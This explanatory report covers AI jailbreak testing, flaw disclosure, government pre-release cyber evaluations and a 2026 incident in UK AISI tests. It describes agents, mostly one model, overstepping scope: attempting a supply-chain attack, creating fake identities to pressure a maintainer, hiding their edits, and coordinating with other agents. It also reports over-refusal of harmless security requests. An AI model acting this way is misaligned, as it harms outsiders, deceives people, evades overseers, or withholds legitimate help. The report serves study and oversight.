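The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It found a fortyfold increase in effort between two models released six months apart, but this was for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI says progress elsewhere has been much more limited. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

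The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and adds that the team's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

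| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI information that a criminal would not have. The testers saw the exact wording of the safeguard policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An outsider would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak, so the last two rows don't show whether OpenAI's cyber safeguards improved between the two models. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities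 and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These two models fit the pattern of earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. AISI also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The effort the developer had put into defences mattered more. Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

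FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, automatically combining known types of attack. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker with the same tools an estimated $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300 in at least some of the domains tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000.

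These prices are for a low-effort attacker, and an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The price differences between models still matter, because a criminal refused by one model can try another. The best safeguards therefore protect the public less if an equally useful model is cheap to break.

### Why finding nothing proves little

FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, but they tested under different conditions. AISI had inside information and human experts, and it tested successive versions while OpenAI was fixing them. FAR.AI used a fixed set of automated attacks and held some back. Its result is evidence that finding a jailbreak with this approach is expensive, but AISI's success makes it weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of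 safety".

Even in the best case, a failed search can only put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 0.03. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can therefore rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent. For larger numbers of attempts, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a tester would need about 3,000 straight failures to bring it down to one in a thousand.

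Independent attempts are not always easy to identify. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether malicious emails could hijack agents built on the model. The threat is different from a criminal user, but the same statistics apply. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks, and no attack succeeded. Counting each run as one attempt gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 3 per cent per run. Counting each of the 16,600 attack emails separately would reduce the limit to about 0.02 per cent per email, which is far lower than the test supports, because one automated attacker wrote all the attack emails and many went to the same agent.

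The larger problem is that real attackers adapt, and the 3 per cent limit applies only to attempts like the tester's. An attacker who drops what fails and builds on what nearly works may have a much better chance on attempt 101 than on the first. Once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, most later requests will succeed, and the limit can't be used to estimate how long it takes to find one.

Safeguards that fully block one jailbreak may still fail against others, as tests of GPT-5.6 show. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With an early version of the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0 per cent under the same attack, and after further fixes it solved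 none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed this attack, but AISI was still finding others.

### The cost to legitimate users

Since no test can show that a jailbreak doesn't exist, a cautious developer blocks more than it needs to. Anthropic calls the extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers refuse some harmless ones. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

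Even an accurate filter may block more defenders than attackers, because most people who ask about security are not criminals. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 80 per cent of these while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 8 malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones, which may still be worthwhile if the 8 would have done enough damage. The 80 per cent catch rate is close to that of OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6, which flagged 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 94.8 per cent for biology. The other numbers are assumptions.

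Developers publish much less about these wrongful refusals than about misuse. OpenAI's GPT-6 results for biology include the share of benign requests that each model handled without refusing too much. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.8 per cent. The table for cyber safety has no such measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Without a similar figure for defenders' requests, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

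Developers can ease this conflict by setting looser limits for verified users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets people and organisations prove their identity and get more help with work such as analysing malware and checking patches. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Developers can also relax the limits for everyone. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some searching for vulnerabilities in source code.

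### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

The criticism that red-teaming is badly defined predates most of these tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, their targets, the testers' resources and the decisions that followed. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that protects few people.

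In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025, Microsoft's red team distinguished red-teaming from benchmarking, because people have to look for harms that no existing benchmark covers. It advised testers to start from what a product can do and where its users will apply it. It also said that the work is never complete and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive. This answers the criticism that red-teaming has no purpose, but supports Feffer and colleagues' view that it can't guarantee safety. Scale's answer to the problem of definition is to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, because two reviewers can otherwise disagree about the same conversation.

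AISI's work on GPT-5.6 was clearly a real test. It found serious failures, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response and published the unflattering result. But OpenAI launched the model when AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards as a whole reduced the risk enough. A sceptic could fairly ask what test result would have stopped the launch.

The lack of agreed definitions had practical consequences for Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that an alleged jailbreak with a narrow range of uses led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. Anthropic replied that it had never aimed to make jailbreaks impossible, only to keep them narrow or very expensive, and that nobody had shown it a worrying one that led to a harmful result. It also disputed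 a researcher's public claim to have broken the safeguards in June. According to Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

After the government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. The company said it was working on a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026). The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 to 4. It combines scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Graders may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

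The baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because freely available models have improved, even if the developer has not changed its safeguards.

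### Outside testers and the flaws they find

Most people who find jailbreaks don't work for a developer or a government institute. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) pointed out that policy relied on periodic audits, which give users no structured way to report what they find after release. Software security has had established procedures for such reports for decades.

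*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) combined these ideas, calling for legal protection, a standard report format and shared systems for passing reports on. It introduced a longer paper by 34 authors from fields including security and law.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but required participants to sign confidentiality agreements that could prevent them from ever publishing their findings, even after a fix. For jailbreaks related to hacking, Anthropic had opened a channel for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This channel did not pay, but anyone could use it without signing such an agreement. Participants could tell other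 affected developers, and could publish once they had agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it did so because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

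Some secrecy is justified because criminals could use a jailbreak published before the developer had fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a limited period of silence, as in software security, after which researchers could describe their findings in general terms. They also want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they are interested parties, but their objection to developers grading their own failures is hard to rebut, since a developer that advertises strong safeguards has an obvious reason to rate a jailbreak as minor.

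In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report of an AI flaw into a form that many developers and security bodies can use (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The reporter must complete only six fields. Carnegie Mellon University hosts the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body for handling software flaws. The university says the centre's experts will review reports submitted through the tool and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where needed. At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

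## US government tests before release, and tests of Chinese open-weight models

Outside researchers usually can't look for flaws in a model until it is released. The US government gets access to some models earlier because CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers.

### Agreements with five developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the government in May 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic already had them, according to CIO Dive. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before public release, assess it again afterwards and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national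 security, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. The announcement doesn't name these models or give any results. CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's updates shows that every assessment of a specific developer's models has been of Chinese models since June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its current mission.

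These reports include scores for American models as a comparison, even for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can learn how well some American models hack with their safeguards off, but generally not what problems CAISI found before a release. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses. But it also means outsiders have to take the quality of the work on trust.

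### The executive order of June 2026

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the agreements were a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. President Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. An order followed on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

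The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a secret process for benchmarking AI hacking ability. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, decides which models count after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI or its agreements.

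The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. It also sets no consequence for a bad result, and gives the NSA no power to delay the release of a model it finds to be exceptionally good at hacking.

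The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a model of the same class became generally available on 9 June. If the framework had existed then, the government could have had access from about 8 March, three months before the public.

That is probably long enough to measure a model's abilities. CAISI completed its assessment of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after the model's release. It is less clear what the government would do with the result. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes someone asking this question and notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The order does set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals,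 community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions suggest that early access could give defenders a head start, even if the release went ahead on schedule.

#### A framework that only participants can read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline, Rozen (2026) reported on 3 August in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Officials discussed the framework with developers on 4 August but announced no agreements afterwards (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, and only participating companies could see it (CBS News, *White House framework for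 testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). An article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer that had seen the tests could train a model to do well or badly on them. This doesn't explain why the framework is also secret. A White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Without the document, outsiders can't tell what a developer agrees to by taking part, or how the government will report what it finds.

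The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to the most powerful models. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, check the assessments, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision, so this would address the risk of error without turning the framework into a licensing system.

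CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), became less secure in the autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the new reporting line had raised concerns about its independence. The halt in publishing was either temporary or partial, since the centre has a draft evaluation guide out for comment until February 2027.

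### Testing models that nobody can recall

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. It downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, as anyone with enough computing power could. This makes the results easier to publish, but the tests come too late for the government to influence the release.

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, which made it less likely that DeepSeek had trained the model on the answers. The hacking benchmark was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. V4 Pro scored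 an estimated 32 per cent, based on a subset of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

CAISI combines results from different benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving. CAISI then estimates V4 Pro's lag by finding when American models reached the same level.

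A single overall score can hide large differences between skills. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark, at 96 per cent, but scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on hacking. CAISI therefore fitted a separate scale for hacking when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses two main cyber benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given the flawed software and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can, collecting flags as it gains more control.

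| Model | ExploitBench, share of flags | CTF-Archive-Diamond, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32% (estimate) |

For these tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, but left their refusal training in place. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and similar in that respect to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Opus 4.6 had scored 46 per cent on the capture-the-flag tasks in the DeepSeek evaluation, about seven points above GLM-5.2. A difference of that size on 285 tasks could be chance, but GLM-5.2's true lag may be slightly longer than the four months between the two releases.

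CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. This difference matters less than it would for a closed model, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusal training.

### How long defenders have

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and cyber ranges including The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network.

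| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
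| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The longer lags on The Last Ones suggest that open models are further behind at sustaining a whole attack than at single tasks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The gap may have narrowed, but the evidence is inconclusive because the old and new estimates overlap and the new one depends on two models. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

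A model's low price may help attackers as much as its ability. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would be useful if V4 Pro's failures were mostly bad luck, but of little use if it always got stuck at the same step.

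By the time a government reports on an open-weight model, attackers may already have it. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after the model's release. The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones is a more useful warning, because defenders can combine it with tests of the best closed models to forecast what anyone will soon be able to download. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a freely available equivalent between August and November. The older estimate of six to ten months would have put it between October and February. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the unusually large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

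In July, the two governments published test results before a model's weights came out. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6, which was five months old by July, had averaged 16 in an earlier AISI test.

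Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers could run only some of their evaluations and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is imprecise. Neither government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights, even if the tests had shown the model to be much more dangerous.

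Only the developer could have done that, and in August Z.ai did briefly hold back a model. It said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then released it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay gave its partners time to find and report some flaws before attackers had the same model.

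### The dispute over voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing want the government to learn what new models can do without slowing their development. The order presents "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said CAISI has the right expertise to evaluate models with companies (JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). Chris Fall, who was CAISI's director at the time of the May agreements, said that working with more companies let the centre expand its work at a critical moment.

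The arrangements have practical advantages. The White House produced a framework in two months, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. CAISI already gets unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which is better access than most outside evaluators have. Developers may also be more candid with testers who can't punish them. A law could require the same access, but a company that feared a ban would have reason to reveal as little as possible.

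Critics object that the companies most in need of testing can refuse it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's acknowledgement of the threat but said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans and called on Congress to act (both reported by California Insider). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that secret benchmarks combined with a 30-day preview could work as an unofficial gate to the market, and that nobody outside could examine how the government used it.

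The first objection is strongest when a test result conflicts with a developer's commercial interest. The public record is mixed. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks. Voluntary testing can inform a cautious developer, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model despite the results.

Testing may also be less voluntary than it looks. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for companies buying AI, because buyers who wanted federal contracts took a risk if their supplier lacked the government's favour. Cooperation did not guarantee that favour, as the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March even though the company was taking part in CAISI's evaluations.

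The government has also acted against a model after release. In June, within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed any power to license new models, it temporarily shut down access to Claude Fable 5. It could do this because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. A shutdown would not have worked for GLM-5.2, released the same month, because anyone could copy that model.

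## The July 2026 incident in the UK government's own tests

Testing models for hacking ability can itself cause harm. In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests acted on the open internet against people and organisations unconnected to it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and found 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond the test's scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to its own model, Claude Mythos 5.

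| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 clearly stands out. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, too few to tell whether any of them was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents did

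In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted a code change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

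As part of the same effort, the agent sent real people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, although AISI had meant to assess each agent separately.

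The most serious attempts failed. A few actions had a limited effect outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm. It concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

### Few limits on the agents

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were common practice among evaluators. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

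AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It says evaluators had not previously known whether models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI thinks models are more likely to overstep limits when a task is nearly impossible. But this can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even with the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

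The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already had a warning from the agent that tried to get into its own evaluation systems. AISI reported that case on 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began. It admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

How much the model is to blame is debatable. The software developer Simon Willison blamed the tester, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026)). There is a good case for this view, because AISI asked the agents to hack, gave them a route to the outside world and, unlike the organisers of an ordinary penetration test, left part of the boundary unstated. But a human tester would hardly take a missing prohibition as permission to deceive strangers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented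 the incident as evidence of a growing control problem. Both explanations can be true, and AISI has since worked on both the test environment and the model's behaviour.

### How AISI found and disclosed the incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Over the following days, it reviewed every run using automated scans and expert analysis.

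Detection was much slower than the response. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so an agent could have been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data taking an unusual route. AISI had no dedicated monitor for the agents' actions during the evaluation. If the agents had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have taken longer to find out.

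Three days is still short compared with some similar cases. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the January incident.

Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, it called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". In the report, AISI identified the models and acknowledged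 its own mistakes, including the misconfigured tasks and the lack of suitable monitoring.

### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this figure depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21 per cent of its runs. Without Mythos 5, the figure would have been 1 run in 79, or about 1.3 per cent.

The 10 runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. The usual margin-of-error formulas therefore don't apply. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so counting them separately makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

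Even a precise rate for this test would be weak evidence about ordinary use, because most users don't ask a model to break into a network and public versions of these models have cyber classifiers. Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. AISI says it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

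Anthropic's wider search is also a poor measure of everyday risk. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no further cases as severe as its four incidents. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough possible signs of internet access to warrant a closer check. In most of the others, the model probably had no opportunity to harm an outsider. To calculate a useful rate, you would need to know how often a model could have attacked someone during ordinary work, and neither organisation has that figure.

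### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

During the test, the Mythos 5 agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the main failure was in the test's design, and clearer information might have prevented the attack. In August, AISI said it could not be certain what the agent had believed and that the evidence was mixed.

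Anthropic had already faced a similar question about its own incidents. On 30 July it described the first three as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested the question by replaying the incident from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, the software running an agent periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns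 or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions, so none of those actions reached real people.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The instruction clearly made attacks much less frequent but did not reliably prevent them, though it might work better in the original prompt, where a tester would normally put it.

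The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue.

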